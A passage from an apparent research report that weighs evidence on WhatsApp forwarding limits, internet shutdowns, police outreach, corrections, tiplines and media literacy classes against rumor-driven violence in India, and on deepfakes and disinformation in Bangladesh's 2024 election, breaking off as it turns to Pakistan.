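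The team repeated the experiment around the 2024 elections in India, South Africa and Brazil, with a final sample of 2,220 people, 653 of them in India. For four weeks, some participants avoided WhatsApp media and others limited their use of the app to a few minutes a day (Ventura and Tucker 2025, *Deactivation Experiments*). Participants saw less misinformation, fewer uncivil political arguments and, again, less political news, but their judgments of accuracy did not improve. *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections* reports that their political attitudes did not change either, although they felt better, particularly if they spent the time offline.

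This is a harsher intervention than any forwarding limit, so its failure to change beliefs is discouraging for limits too. But the comparison is imperfect, because a person who stops opening videos still lives among neighbors who watch them, while a forwarding limit reduces what the whole village receives. Asking someone after an election whether a headline about a candidate is true also does not show what they would do on hearing that a child had been taken.

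None of this research on WhatsApp measures violence. Comparing lynchings in India before and after July 2018 would not show whether the forwarding limit reduced them, because police began their campaigns in villages at about the same time as WhatsApp introduced the limit.

### Shutdowns and the problem of expected trouble

State governments in India have ordered about half of the world's known internet shutdowns, according to *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (Rydzak, 2019). Indonesia restricted social media during the Jakarta riots of May 2019, Pakistan cut mobile service on polling day in February 2024, and Bangladesh cut the internet during the uprising of July 2024.

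Rydzak compared records of Indian shutdowns with records of protest and violence. Shutdowns were associated with more of both, but much more strongly with violence. He argues that people cut off by a shutdown replace peaceful tactics with violent ones, because violence requires less communication than peaceful protest, whose organizers have to tell people where to come and how to behave. He also found that when state violence accompanied a shutdown, peaceful action tended to increase.

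One objection is that governments order shutdowns where they already expect trouble, so a district that had both a shutdown and a riot might have had the riot anyway. Rydzak's state-level analysis addresses this mainly by adjusting for earlier unrest, but that adjustment cannot capture threats that officials have heard about and that do not yet appear in the data.

Indian officials order internet shutdowns by district, but a few rural phone towers have a range of more than 20 kilometers, so towers in a neighboring district may continue to serve parts of the area shut down. *Disconnecting Dissent* (Schiller, 2024), a preliminary draft, compares subdistricts that lost their own towers but still received a neighboring district's signal over at least half their area with adjoining subdistricts that were fully cut off. The same order covered both, so officials presumably had the same fears about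 both.

In the week after a shutdown order, riots fell by about 0.46 per subdistrict where people still had a signal, but by only about 0.21 where they did not. Before the order, there was no significant difference between the two groups. Schiller concludes that shutdowns increase riots compared with what would otherwise have happened, and found no detectable effect on peaceful protests. Officials might sincerely believe that shutdowns work because they order them when unrest is at its worst, and it then fades, as it usually would have without a shutdown.

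This is the best causal evidence on the question, but it is weaker than the headline result suggests. It compares 102 subdistricts that had a signal with 128 that did not, and the effect is only marginally significant in the most cautious statistical analysis. The draft leaves out Jammu and Kashmir, the region with the most frequent shutdowns. It also includes only subdistricts with some recorded unrest in the two weeks around a shutdown, so it would miss places where an early shutdown prevented unrest altogether.

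### The case for short local shutdowns

The police argument is roughly that a video of a killing or an insult can bring people from the next town within hours. In their view, a mobile data blackout of a night or two in one district stops the video and the call to gather from spreading, gives officers time to get into position, and ends before it does much damage.

*Online speech and communal conflict* (Schutte, Karell and Barrett, 2025) offers some support for the first half of this. The study compared 22.4 million posts on Koo, an Indian rival to Twitter that was popular with Hindu nationalists, with records of attacks on Muslims and Christians in ten northern and central states. Attacks increased the day after a rise in the share of activity using hashtags based on "Jai Shri Ram" ("Glory to Lord Ram"), a devotional phrase that has also become a battle cry. This link weakened as internet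 outages spread to more districts of a state. The researchers excluded shutdowns that officials had ordered over communal tension, which removes much of the bias from officials cutting access where they expected violence.

That finding concerns whether online speech matters and does not show that outages reduced the total number of attacks. The data are observational and cover only 99 attacks in the main period, some of which were harassment with no physical violence. Shutdowns also block posts calling for calm. Hashtags invoking Kabir, a 15th-century saint associated with harmony between Hindus and Muslims, were followed by fewer attacks, and outages erased that link too.

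A shutdown also blocks corrections, which matters most when the authorities are wrong. ThePrint discusses the example of Sri Lanka, where the government blocked social media after the 2019 Easter bombings. Police still wrongly named a student at Brown University in the United States as a terrorist, and the media repeated the claim.

A shutdown can also come too late, as it would have at Rainpada, where the crowd acted within a day and probably nobody outside the village needed to hear about it. In Muzaffarnagar, organizers had about ten days to assemble their meeting. If a short shutdown can work anywhere, it is in a case like this, where people need time and messages to gather. But police there could also have banned the meeting and blocked the road.

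Schiller's draft doesn't separate shutdowns of a day from longer ones, so the narrowest version of the police argument remains untested. Indian governments often impose much broader shutdowns. Human Rights Watch calls shutdowns a default policing tactic and cites a count of 187 worldwide in 2022, 84 of them in India. Officials have used them to prevent cheating in school exams. In 2023 they cut mobile internet across Punjab for three days while police hunted one separatist leader, and blocked the internet in Manipur for weeks. Schiller notes that many poor Indians need a connection to collect subsidized food or to work under the government's job guarantee.

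Danger also does not seem to be the only factor in where governments shut down the internet. Miner (2025), in *Strategic disruptions*, found that the pattern of shutdowns in India fits a theory in which governments target political opponents. An analysis published by IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, found that shutdowns most often follow violence by groups linked to the opposition. According to an analysis described on Verfassungsblog, shutdowns affected an average of 9.6 districts a month in states where the BJP was in government between 2012 and 2020, and 2.7 in other states. Differences in unrest between the states could explain some of that gap. Even so, officials' claim that they act only on the level of threat is hard to accept.

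### Nepal's platform ban

A much larger restriction went badly in Nepal. On September 4, 2025, the government ordered internet providers to block 26 platforms, including Facebook, WhatsApp and YouTube, because they had not registered with the communications ministry. It said registration would help it deal with false news, hate speech and fraud. Many young Nepalis were already angry about corruption and politicians' children showing off their wealth online, and took the ban as an attempt to silence them.

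On September 8 protesters marched in Kathmandu and other cities. Police fired on the crowds, and 19 people died that day. The government lifted the ban the same night, but by then people were angrier about the deaths than about the ban. The next day crowds burned the parliament building, and the prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned. More than 70 people died in all.

Participants named Nepal's ban as a reason for marching, which meets the second grade of evidence, citation. Corruption was the older cause, and it is impossible to know whether protests on that scale would have happened without the ban. The ban was also national and open-ended, and was not a response to a riot, so it is a poor guide to what happens when police cut mobile data in one town for a night. Shutdowns seem to provoke protest against themselves much less often in India, where Schiller found that descriptions of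 fewer than 0.5% of the protests around shutdowns mentioned the shutdown.

The ban was also a failure on its own terms. TikTok had registered and stayed online, and protesters used it to organize.

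## Police outreach, corrections and media literacy classes, from 2018

Police officers, fact-checkers and teachers have tried to change what people believe or do when they receive a rumor, whereas forwarding limits and shutdowns act on the messages. Researchers have tested corrections and classes in randomized trials, mostly in India. Police outreach aims most directly at preventing violence, but it has the weakest evidence.

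### Village constables in Telangana

In late March 2018, a village constable in Jogulamba Gadwal, a poor farming district in the southern Indian state of Telangana, told his police chief that people had begun sleeping indoors despite heat that normally drove them outside. The chief, Rema Rajeshwari, sent teams to other villages, where they found the same thing. BBC's *The Indian policewoman who stopped WhatsApp mob killings* reports that officers then found 30 to 35 viral videos and photos on villagers' phones, including a doctored video of a man's disembowelment and the shortened child-safety film from Karachi. A voice message in Telugu, the local language, warned of a gang that stole organs.

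Rajeshwari (2018), in *Fighting new age misinformation war with traditional weapons*, describes choosing to send officers to talk to villagers rather than trace the people who made the clips, which WhatsApp's encryption made almost impossible. The campaign lasted 45 days. Constables, each assigned to one village, went door to door showing people the fake clips and warning them that spreading such material was a crime. The police then trained village drummers, who traditionally make public announcements, to gather a crowd and deliver the message in one minute. Rajeshwari also trained 427 village heads in Gadwal and neighboring Wanaparthy. In the last phase, officers and folk singers performed songs about false rumors. Barely half of the villagers could read, and Rajeshwari said in The News Minute's *In this WhatsApp obsessed Telangana dist, cops teach locals* that pictures had swayed people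 more than text. Constables also joined village WhatsApp groups, patrolled at night and put their phone numbers on walls.

The campaign's phone numbers may have mattered more than its songs. On May 11, about six weeks after the campaign began, two female folk singers who had missed the last bus took shelter in a village temple. A villager decided that they looked like the kidnappers in a WhatsApp video, and within about ten minutes the whole village had gathered. People dragged the women out, tied them up and beat them. An elderly man phoned the police. Four officers pushed through a crowd of more than 200 and rescued the women with some elders' help. The officers then spent three hours showing the women's identity papers to one villager after another.

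The BBC reports 13 such incidents in April and May. In one, a crowd beat a man who was hiding in a field to meet his lover. Again, a villager called the police in time. In another, two teenagers who had quarreled with a shepherd shared his picture with a message calling him a child snatcher, and people in the next village attacked him.

Nobody died over the rumors in the more than 400 villages where they had spread. The Quint's *How Telangana Cop Rema Rajeshwari Tamed WhatsApp Fake News* reports that Gadwal still had no killings over WhatsApp rumors more than eight months later. NDTV's *Top officer's efforts help prevent mob violence in Telangana villages* calls the district "incident-free", although there were 13 incidents. NDTV compares the district only with nearby places that it chose because mobs had killed people there.

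The absence of deaths is weak evidence that the campaign worked. India has roughly 600,000 villages, and the BBC counted at least 25 lynching deaths over these rumors in the months after April 2018. At that rate, about 0.02 deaths would be expected in 400 villages picked at random, so almost any such group would have had none. Gadwal was far more dangerous than average, though, as the 13 incidents show, and crowds like the one at the temple have killed people elsewhere. The rescues are better evidence. In at least two cases a villager knew whom to call, and officers were near enough and bold enough to step in. (A police officer in Lahore, Pakistan, similarly saved a woman from a blasphemy mob in February 2024.) The campaign seems to have saved people mainly by making the police easy to reach, since many villagers still believed the rumor.

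Nobody appears to have evaluated the campaign against a comparison group, although police in the same state had taken part in a randomized trial. According to J-PAL's *Street Police Patrolling Effects To Reduce Crime Against Women in Public Spaces*, police in Hyderabad, the state capital, let researchers randomly assign 350 harassment hotspots to three groups. Uniformed officers patrolled 100, undercover officers patrolled another 100, and 150 got ordinary policing. Researchers could assign villages to outreach in the same way. Deaths would be too rare to compare, so they would have to count crowds or attacks.

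Other campaigns did worse, or at least started later. According to Scroll.in, police in Karbi Anglong, in the northeastern state of Assam, went to talk to villagers after a mob had lynched two men, but all the male villagers had fled for fear of arrest. The state police chief had to redesign the program. Firstpost's *Bidar lynching* argues that a killing in Karnataka, the state next to Telangana, showed that police outreach was not working and that WhatsApp's newspaper advertisements that week had achieved nothing. But a single death, or the absence of deaths, is weak evidence of whether such campaigns work.

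### The announcer killed in Tripura

Tripura, a small state in northeast India, also sent people out to warn against rumors, and a mob killed one of them. On June 26, 2018, people near Agartala, the state capital, found an 11-year-old boy dead. A rumor spread that someone had cut out his kidney, and a local newspaper printed the claim. The next day the chief minister, Biplab Kumar Deb, denied it and cited an autopsy that had found the organs intact, according to The Assam Tribune's *Tripura CM rubbishes social media reports*.

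Deb's education minister, Ratan Lal Nath, undercut him. NDTV's *Tripura minister endorses deadly fake news, then blames CPM* reports that Nath, surrounded by the boy's family and a crowd of villagers, said locals had told him of cuts where the kidney had been removed. The Morung Express' *Tripura minister defends remark on organ harvesting from boy* reports that Nath later claimed there might have been a riot if he had not made this remark.

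Tripura's information and culture department had hired Sukanta Chakraborty, 33, to make announcements against rumors. He was paid 500 rupees a day, about $7, according to The Quint's *Man hired to prevent lynching lynched in Tripura*. On June 28 he was in a vehicle with a loudspeaker in Kalachhara, near the Bangladesh border. A mob decided that he was a kidnapper, beat him to death and severely beat the driver, according to Business Standard's *Another man lynched in Tripura*. A policeman traveling with him failed to stop the attack. Mobs killed two other people in the state that day, and the authorities cut internet and mobile messaging for 48 hours, according to Newsweek Pakistan's *India's Tripura cuts internet after three new lynchings*. The police later suspended four of their own personnel who had been in the area on other business, according to The Assam Tribune's *4 cops suspended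 over lynching of campaigner*.

The obvious difference from Gadwal is that police there used constables, drummers and village heads whom people already knew. Chakraborty came from the same part of Tripura, but to villagers he was a strange man arriving in a vehicle to talk about kidnappers, which was close to what people who had heard the rumor were looking out for. Banaji and Bhat found that Indians judged a WhatsApp message mainly by who had sent it, and the same seems to apply to loudspeaker announcements.

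The choice of messenger may not fully explain the difference. Rajeshwari had weeks to prepare, while officials in Tripura had two days and had to explain a child's death as a minister repeated the rumor. Crowds also attacked people in Gadwal after constables had visited. The safest conclusion is that a government should not send a stranger into a frightened village with only one policeman.

### Corrections from other users

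Because WhatsApp is encrypted, a correction there usually has to come from someone else in the chat. *I Don't Think That's True, Bro!* (Badrinathan and Chauchard, 2023) tested such peer corrections in an online experiment with about 5,100 Indians. Corrections substantially reduced belief in false claims, and citing a source added little, which suggests that ordinary users can help without doing research.

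Two later papers make the result look less general. Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025), in *Countering Misinformation Early*, point out that the benefits appeared among urban Indians who speak English and use the internet. The people in the village crowds of 2018 were very different. Altay, Andı, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025), in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, found much weaker effects even online. In March 2021 they showed 1,000 Indians real Facebook posts about COVID-19, some with a short comment saying the post was false. The comment lowered belief by about 5%, which was not statistically significant. A comment linking to a fact-check lowered it by about 11%, which was significant, but the difference between the two kinds of comment could be chance. Participants' stated willingness to share the posts fell by similar amounts.

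Corrections in family groups may work better than a comment from an unknown Facebook user because they come from people the reader knows, but they may also be rarer. Badrinathan told Masih (2025), in *India's Misinformation Problem Is Deeply Social*, that Indian children learn to defer to their elders, so nobody questions what an uncle forwards. Experiments that supply the correction do not measure how often people would write one themselves.

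### What tiplines caught in 2019 and 2021

A tipline lets people check a doubtful message without confronting the relative who shared it. During India's 2019 national election, the Indian organization PROTO ran one on WhatsApp and received nearly 158,000 messages in four months. In *Tiplines to uncover misinformation on encrypted platforms* (2022), Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues compared these messages with posts that Garimella and Eckles had collected from public political groups over the same months.

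The tipline received 67% of the images that users had shared more than 100 times in those public groups, and 23% of the text messages. About 80% of the most-shared tenth of images reached the tipline before they appeared in the groups, compared with about half of all images. The most-shared images had probably been spreading in private chats first. Fact-checkers who watched open platforms such as Twitter saw much less of this material. Only 12 of 119 widely shared text messages matched anything Indian fact-checkers had published.

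Here "caught" means only that at least one person sent the item in. Kazemi and colleagues had no data on which tips PROTO checked or answered, so the 67% measures only detection. For images that appeared both in public groups and among the tips, about 39% of the public-group shares came after the first tip. Even if PROTO had checked every image instantly and stopped all further sharing, about three-fifths of the shares would already have happened.

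*WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (Shahi and Hale, 2025) examines 580 text claims that 451 people sent to a group of six fact-checking organizations during elections in four states and one territory. The average time from the first tip to a published answer was 2.92 days. Fact-checkers couldn't give a verdict on about two-thirds of the claims, many of which were vague or off topic. The data cannot show what share of viral messages these tiplines caught.

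Kazemi and colleagues found that half of the tips about a given claim arrived within about five hours. If the 2021 rumors moved at a similar speed, most people who asked about a new claim did so days before an answer was ready. The crowd at the temple in Gadwal formed in ten minutes. Tiplines are better suited to old rumors, because users get an immediate reply if fact-checkers have already dealt with the claim. BOOM had already exposed the Karachi film, so a tipline could have answered questions about it immediately.

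A tipline can find a picture that an AI system made that morning because, unlike the image database that Garimella and Eckles proposed, it needs only one report from a suspicious user. Indian fact-checkers set up a deepfake tipline for the 2024 election. Somebody still has to work out whether each picture is real, which causes a delay.

### One lesson or a term of lessons

Teaching people to recognize falsehoods in advance would avoid the delay, if it works. *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* (Badrinathan, 2021) reports the first large test in India, a randomized trial with 1,224 participants in Bihar, one of the country's poorest states, during the 2019 election. An hour of in-person training on how to verify information did not improve people's ability to identify misinformation on average. Supporters of the ruling party, the BJP, became worse at judging stories that suited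 their side. Badrinathan reads this as motivated reasoning, in which people use whatever skills they have to defend what they already want to believe.

Amar and colleagues, including Badrinathan, returned to Bihar with a much longer program. They recruited 13,592 students aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages and randomly chose which villages would get media literacy classes. Students in the other villages took conversational English classes, so that both groups had similar teaching time and attention. Between November 2023 and March 2024, each group had four 90-minute sessions in community libraries, with homework in between. A state government agency, Jeevika, offered the program as an official course with a certificate.

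The media literacy lessons covered biases, the reliability of sources and how to verify a claim. In one exercise, a student played a parent who shared a false story at dinner, and another tried to correct it. Nearly all the examples concerned health, because the partnership with the government kept politics out of the lessons.

Afterward, students rated the accuracy of eight health claims, four true and four false. The classes had never mentioned six of them. Students who had taken the course were 0.32 standard deviations better at telling true claims from false ones. Amar and colleagues estimate that the program moved the typical student from the 50th to the 61st percentile. Students who had taken the course were also 0.21 standard deviations more discerning about what they said they would share.

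About four months after the classes ended, the researchers phoned 2,059 of the students. The gain on health claims was still 0.26, and the gain on political stories that had gone viral during the 2024 election, which the course had not covered, was 0.31. One parent or guardian from each household also answered questions. Those whose children had taken the course did 0.27 better on health claims, but the researchers could not show a reliable gain for them on other topics.

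These are strong results, but it's hard to say why the program succeeded where the one-hour session had failed. The program was longer, but it also taught teenagers instead of adults, avoided politics, took place outside an election campaign and had a trusted agency behind it. Amar and colleagues hired the two sets of teachers separately, so some of the gain may come from better teachers. They found no sign of the partisan backlash, but their check for it was crude. Because the government was involved, they could not ask families about party loyalty, and instead estimated it from local leaders' accounts of how each caste voted.

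A Pakistani trial by Ali and Qazi, published in 2023, suggests that a short lesson can work when it includes personal feedback. A three-minute video about fake news had no significant effect by itself on people in cities. When an interviewer also gave participants feedback on how they had dealt with false stories before, their ability to spot such stories improved by 0.14 standard deviations. Amar and colleagues overstate the case when they write that every earlier media literacy trial in the Global South had found no effect, since they themselves cite gains of 0.12 to 0.15 from a four-minute video in Côte d'Ivoire.

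The trials of corrections and of teaching all used surveys to measure which claims people said they believed or would share. None measured violence or recorded what people actually forwarded. In Gadwal, one man saved the two singers because he was willing to act against his neighbors. The Bihar program came closest to testing that kind of willingness, but its results on this were weaker. Students said they were less likely to pass on a friend's false story, but they were no more willing to correct the friend. The course also had no overall effect on whether students volunteered as "truth ambassadors" to counter false claims during a crisis, although boys became more willing.

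None of the trials set out to test AI-made items. Some of the viral political stories in the Bihar follow-up could have included synthetic media, but Amar and colleagues do not identify any. Badrinathan told Masih that students could apply the same reasoning to deepfakes, and that India had not yet solved the problem of misinformation made without AI. Some of the course's lessons, such as being wary of emotional language and asking who is making the claim, should carry over to AI-made items. But one session taught students to use reverse image search and to look for the "forwarded many times" label, and neither helps with a freshly generated picture.

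Schoenberger, writing in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, reports two concerns about expanding the program: politicians who benefit from misinformation may not want the course in schools, and nobody has found a way to teach it to adults. Amar and colleagues put the cost at $4.84 per student, or under $1 if ordinary public school teachers took over and the curriculum already existed. But the cheaper version is untested. They hired their own teachers because absenteeism in Bihar's schools is so high, and they warn that the results might not hold in regular public schools.

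## Bangladesh, January 2024: false withdrawal videos and a boycotted election

Bangladesh voted on January 7, 2024, before the other three countries, and the winner was known in advance. The main opposition party, the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP), refused to take part unless Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina resigned and a neutral administration ran the vote. On October 28, 2023, a BNP rally in Dhaka turned into a street battle in which a police officer died. A senior BNP official later counted at least 27,507 arrests of party members over the next twelve weeks. The party called strikes and blockades, and there were 100 arson attacks in the first half of November, many of them on buses. The *NDI/IRI Joint Technical Assessment Mission (TAM) Final Report* (2024), by two American democracy organizations that sent analysts to study election violence, records eight deaths from fires on two trains,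 on December 19 and January 5. Hasina's Awami League won 223 of the 300 seats, and independents closely linked to it won 62. Turnout was 40.9%, compared with an official 80% in 2018, according to International IDEA's *Bangladesh General Election, 7 January 2024*.

### Two candidates who had not withdrawn

Around polling day, videos on Facebook appeared to show two independent candidates, Abdullah Nahid Nigar in Gaibandha-1 and Beauty Begum in Bogura-2, withdrawing and endorsing a rival. Neither had withdrawn. BOOM (2024) dates both clips to the eve of the vote, while Raso's *Fake News of Candidate withdrawing from election circulated on Facebook* dates Nigar's to polling day.

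The caption on Nigar's video said she was respecting the prime minister's decision and asked people to vote for Shamim Haider Patwari of the Jatiya Party, who held the seat. The lie was believable because the Awami League had already withdrawn its own candidate from Gaibandha-1 under an agreement with the Jatiya Party, and voters could easily imagine Hasina asking Nigar to stand aside too.

Raso, who works for the Bangladeshi fact-checking group Dismislab, exposed the video without sophisticated tools. The lips did not match the words, the voice was not Nigar's, and the maker had animated a still photograph from her Facebook profile. Nigar's two real pages, with about 4,000 and 6,500 likes, had posted warnings and pictures of her visiting polling centers. Raso seems to have published the check while Nigar was still a candidate, which would make it far faster than the average of nearly three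 days on India's tiplines in 2021. It was fast because Nigar could deny the story herself. Uttam Kumar Barua, who was accused in Ramu on the basis of a forged screenshot, had no campaign staff or followers to deny the accusation for him.

A Facebook page called Gaibandha Gazette spread Nigar's clip, and one called Bornil Bogura spread Begum's. According to Aman, in *How disinformation played during the Bangladesh national election*, both pages opened on the same day and the two videos had very similar wording. This suggests that the same person or group made both videos, but Aman does not name a maker.

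Nigar won and Begum lost by fewer than 3,000 votes, but it is not known whether the videos affected either result. The two constituencies had about 720,000 voters between them, so if they were of similar size, Begum's margin of defeat was under 1% of the electorate. The video could have caused her defeat if it led about 3,000 of her supporters to stay at home, or half that number to switch to her rival. But there is no record of how many of her supporters saw or believed it, and nobody polled them before and after. Aman reads comments such as "Good news" as a sign that many viewers were fooled. They probably were, but people who were pleased to see a candidate drop out were unlikely to have been planning to vote for that candidate. Nigar's victory doesn't show that the video about her was harmless, because she might have won by more without it.

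Similar false claims also circulated without AI. A candidate in another Bogura seat said someone had hacked his Facebook account to announce his withdrawal. In Naogaon-5, a fake account posted a card in which an independent appeared to endorse the Awami League, and in Chattagram-8 someone altered a photocard from the channel DBC News. These took less work than a talking video, and Aman does not suggest they were less convincing.

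### The newsreader and the Gaza clip

In December 2023, a month before the election, the Financial Times described several AI-made political videos in Bangladesh, including one in which an AI-generated newsreader accused American diplomats of interfering in the election. Global Voices' *Bangladesh* (2024) reports that the newspaper found pro-government outlets and influencers had promoted such material, made with cheap tools from AI start-ups.

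The most damaging clip was probably an early December deepfake of Tarique Rahman, who led the BNP from exile. It showed him urging people not to criticize Israel's bombardment of Gaza, a very unpopular position in a mostly Muslim country. Fact-checkers at FactWatch exposed it, and Meta removed the videos that the Financial Times had reported on, according to BOOM.

Tarique Rahman was also unusually easy to fake. According to Freedom House's *Bangladesh*, a High Court order had since 2015 banned publishing, in print or online, anything he said while he was evading arrest. A Bangladeshi newspaper that printed his denial would have risked breaking the order, and voters had few recent genuine speeches to compare with the fake.

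### What the 1.9% figure measures

In a study published by FactWatch, Rahman, Dip and colleagues (2024) collected 200 fact-checks of social media posts, mainly on Facebook. The fact-checks came from FactWatch, AFP, BOOM Bangladesh and Rumor Scanner, and ran from November 15, when the Election Commission announced the election schedule, to polling day. Removing duplicates left 157 false or misleading items, of which three (1.9%) were deepfake videos.

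They also counted the techniques behind the items:

| Technique | Share | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Altered videos or images | 43.9% | Edited pictures, or old clips joined together |
| Clickbait thumbnails | 24.5% | A cover image making a claim unrelated to the video |
| Out of context | 18% | An old event presented as new |
| Fake quotes | 7.2% | Invented statements by well-known people |
| Manipulated soundtracks | 3.6% | New audio over real video |
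| Fake notices | 2.7% | Forged party press releases |

Old footage is more common than the third row suggests, because the first row also includes compilations of old clips. Aman describes a post from the eve of the vote that used a video at least six weeks old as evidence that violence had broken out in Dhaka.

The 1.9% is the AI-generated share of items that four organizations chose to debunk, although Heinmaa and Schaible (2025), in *Safeguarding Democracy*, give it as the AI-generated share of misleading content in the campaign. Rahman and colleagues mention fake recordings of politicians' phone calls but left them out because fact-checkers had not covered them. Global Voices notes that explicit AI-made videos of several female leaders also circulated widely, but the study's topics include nothing of that kind. BOOM describes five political deepfakes, two of them undated clips from 2023.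 Counting all five would raise the share only to about 3%.

Fact-check counts also don't measure how many people saw each item. In the FactWatch sample, about 24% of items targeted the Awami League and 22% the opposition, yet AFP reported that disinformation before the vote mostly targeted the BNP, according to Prothom Alo's *Facebook removes accounts linked to Awami League*. Both could be true if the attacks on the BNP reached more people. NDI and IRI found a similar gap in 387 election-related Facebook posts containing political insults from the first two weeks of January. BNP supporters wrote more of the posts, but the Awami League's drew five times as much engagement.

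Even so, AI clearly played a small part. Rahman and colleagues attribute this mainly to the boycott, since few people would invest in deceiving voters when the result was already settled. If they are right, the low figure is a poor guide to what would happen in a contested election. In *2026 election misinformation trends*, Raso (2026) found AI in around 12% of the debunked items about the February 2026 election.

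### Who attacked whom

NDI and IRI sent four analysts, who worked in Bangladesh from December 20 to February 1. Their interviewees generally thought there had been less violence than at earlier elections. The highest press count of deaths before polling day was 21. Roughly 100 people died in political violence in the year before the 2018 election and 500 in the year before the 2014 election, though those figures cover much longer periods than the press count.

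Most of the violence was within the ruling party. Because the BNP was absent, the real contests were between Awami League nominees and independents who usually belonged to the same party. Their supporters fought each other, attacked processions and burned campaign offices. The Center for Governance Studies counted 333 violent incidents in 131 constituencies during the campaign. The incidents were concentrated where the race between two candidates was close, much as the killings in Gujarat in 2002 were most likely where the BJP faced its tightest races.

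Arsonists also attacked the election itself, setting fire to at least 14 polling centers just before the vote. Police arrested BNP supporters over arson attacks, and the party denied involvement. People in authority also spread rumors about the violence. Government officials blamed the BNP for the train fires almost at once, with little evidence, and the BNP accused the government of staging violence to discredit the boycott. Nobody had been charged by the time the observers reported in March.

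After the vote, both sides of the Awami League's internal dispute attacked Hindus over how they were presumed to have voted. Supporters of the winning candidate attacked Hindus in Debidwar, and supporters of the losing candidate attacked Hindu homes in Kushtia. On January 9, a 35-year-old Hindu man who had backed an Awami League nominee was killed in Jhenaidah. People in his community believe the killing was revenge.

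The observers connect none of these attacks to a rumor or a clip. This is some evidence against a link, because the online environment was one of the mission's four subjects. But the government kept the analysts under surveillance, some of the people they interviewed were afraid to speak, and their Facebook search looked for insults, which would have missed most rumors. About 8% of the FactWatch items, or some 13 posts, tried to provoke violence, typically by presenting old footage of clashes as current and calling for action. Rahman and colleagues do not match any of these posts to an attack, so even the lowest grade of evidence, circulation before the violence, is missing. In Debidwar and Kushtia, the attackers seem to have inferred how their neighbors voted from the neighbors' religion, which they could do without seeing a clip.

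### Police on the streets and officials online

NDI and IRI attribute the lower violence to the boycott and heavier security. The government deployed about 800,000 security personnel, and its election security budget was 189% larger than for the previous vote. The Election Commission also had more than 1,300 officials and police officers transferred, most of them to break up their local ties to politicians.

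The boycott cannot fully explain why the 2024 election was less violent, because the BNP also boycotted the much bloodier 2014 election. That makes it more plausible that security helped. The policing is hard to recommend as a model, though, since the same police were arresting thousands of opposition members, and several interviewees said officers overlooked attacks by ruling party supporters. Nobody has separated the effect of guarding polling centers from the effect of jailing the opposition.

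Officials did much less about false stories. In 2018 the Election Commission had a team watching social media around the clock. Two weeks after announcing the 2024 election schedule, it had taken no visible steps, and talks with Meta had stalled, according to bdnews24.com's *Social media rumours, misinformation a big challenge for EC before election* (2023). Police told the observers that they had received no complaints of disinformation. The candidate in Bogura had filed one about the false claim that he had withdrawn, but police may have recorded it as hacking.

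The National Telecommunication Monitoring Centre, an intelligence agency, had reviewed 35,897 Facebook posts by polling day and judged 776 to be fake. It could not delete them, because no Bangladeshi agency can remove content from Facebook without asking the company, according to a security analyst in BenarNews' *Bangladesh polls body asks Facebook's parent to remove 'disinformation' in election run-up*. Meta removed 36 of the 776, less than 5%, for breaking its rules. NDI and IRI take this as a sign that the monitoring was political. It may be, but Meta's rules also allow some false statements. Meta acted on more content when officials cited local law, restricting access to over 3,300 items that the telecom regulator reported in the second half of 2023, according to Freedom House.

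### The proposal to block Facebook

On November 1, 2023, the government's chief information officer suggested shutting down Facebook on polling day to stop rumors, and several senior civil servants agreed, according to Prothom Alo's *Facebook shutdown on election day proposed at inter-ministerial meeting*. The election commission never adopted the idea. In March 2023, the chief election commissioner had argued that cutting phone services during a vote makes people suspicious. NDI and IRI measured internet speeds near polling stations in and around Dhaka on election day and found no deliberate slowdown.

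Blocking Facebook might have stopped the two withdrawal videos from spreading that day. It would also have blocked Nigar's warnings there and left her supporters with whatever they had heard the night before.

The telecom regulator cut the internet for nine hours around the BNP's rally on October 28. Around polling day, measurements showed signs of blocking at four news sites, including the newspapers Manab Zamin and Samakal, according to OONI's *Bangladesh blocked news media websites amid 2024 general elections*. Voters might have used outlets like these to check rumors.

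### Two security laws

The Digital Security Act of 2018 made it a crime to spread false, offensive, threatening or defamatory information by digital means. The police and courts used it so heavily against critics that the government replaced it in September 2023 with the Cyber Security Act, which kept many of the same offenses with lighter penalties. Civil society groups told NDI and IRI that people affiliated with the Awami League filed dozens of defamation cases against news outlets in 2023. The party could benefit from these cases while denying any part in them.

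Police told the observers that they brought no cases under the new law during the election period. The makers of the withdrawal videos therefore were not charged under it then, although a false announcement in a candidate's name is a much clearer offense than most of what the old law had punished. The law still affected journalists, who told the observers that they censored themselves. This probably made rumors harder to correct, since a reporter afraid to write about the ruling party will also hesitate to debunk a story that helps it.

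### Meta's removal of fake accounts

Meta took down 50 Facebook accounts and 98 pages for "coordinated inauthentic behavior", its term for networks that use fake accounts to manipulate public debate. It linked them to the Awami League and the Centre for Research and Information, a think tank. Some pages posed as news outlets, and a few used the BNP's name while posting against it, according to The Daily Star's *Meta removes 50 FB accounts, 98 pages linked to AL, CRI* (2024).

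This action targeted the people behind the posts, so it could in principle stop material that no fact-checker had yet seen. But Meta announced it on May 29, almost five months after the vote, and dated it to the first quarter of the year, so some of the network may still have been running on polling day. It was also small compared with the activity found in research described by The Daily Star. That research found about 700 pages posing as news outlets or community groups before the election, with identical posts, some of them altered images or deepfakes, appearing on several pages within seconds.

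## Pakistan, February 2024 and after: cloned speeches, a phone shutdown and a false-news law

Pakistan voted on February 8, 2024, a month after Bangladesh. As in Bangladesh, forgers made candidates appear to drop out just before the vote. Forgers in Pakistan also had an advantage because the country's most popular opposition politician was in prison and already spoke to his supporters through a cloned voice.

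Imran Khan, a former cricket star, was prime minister from 2018 until parliament removed him in April 2022. His arrest in May 2023 set off nationwide protests, including attacks on military installations, and police detained hundreds of members and supporters of his party, Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf (PTI). He went to prison that August. In January 2024 the Supreme Court upheld a decision to take away PTI's election symbol, a cricket bat. Many Pakistani voters find their candidate by the picture on the ballot, and PTI's candidates now had to run as independents with different symbols, such as a flamingo for Sher Afzal Marwat, a senior party figure.

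### Speeches from prison

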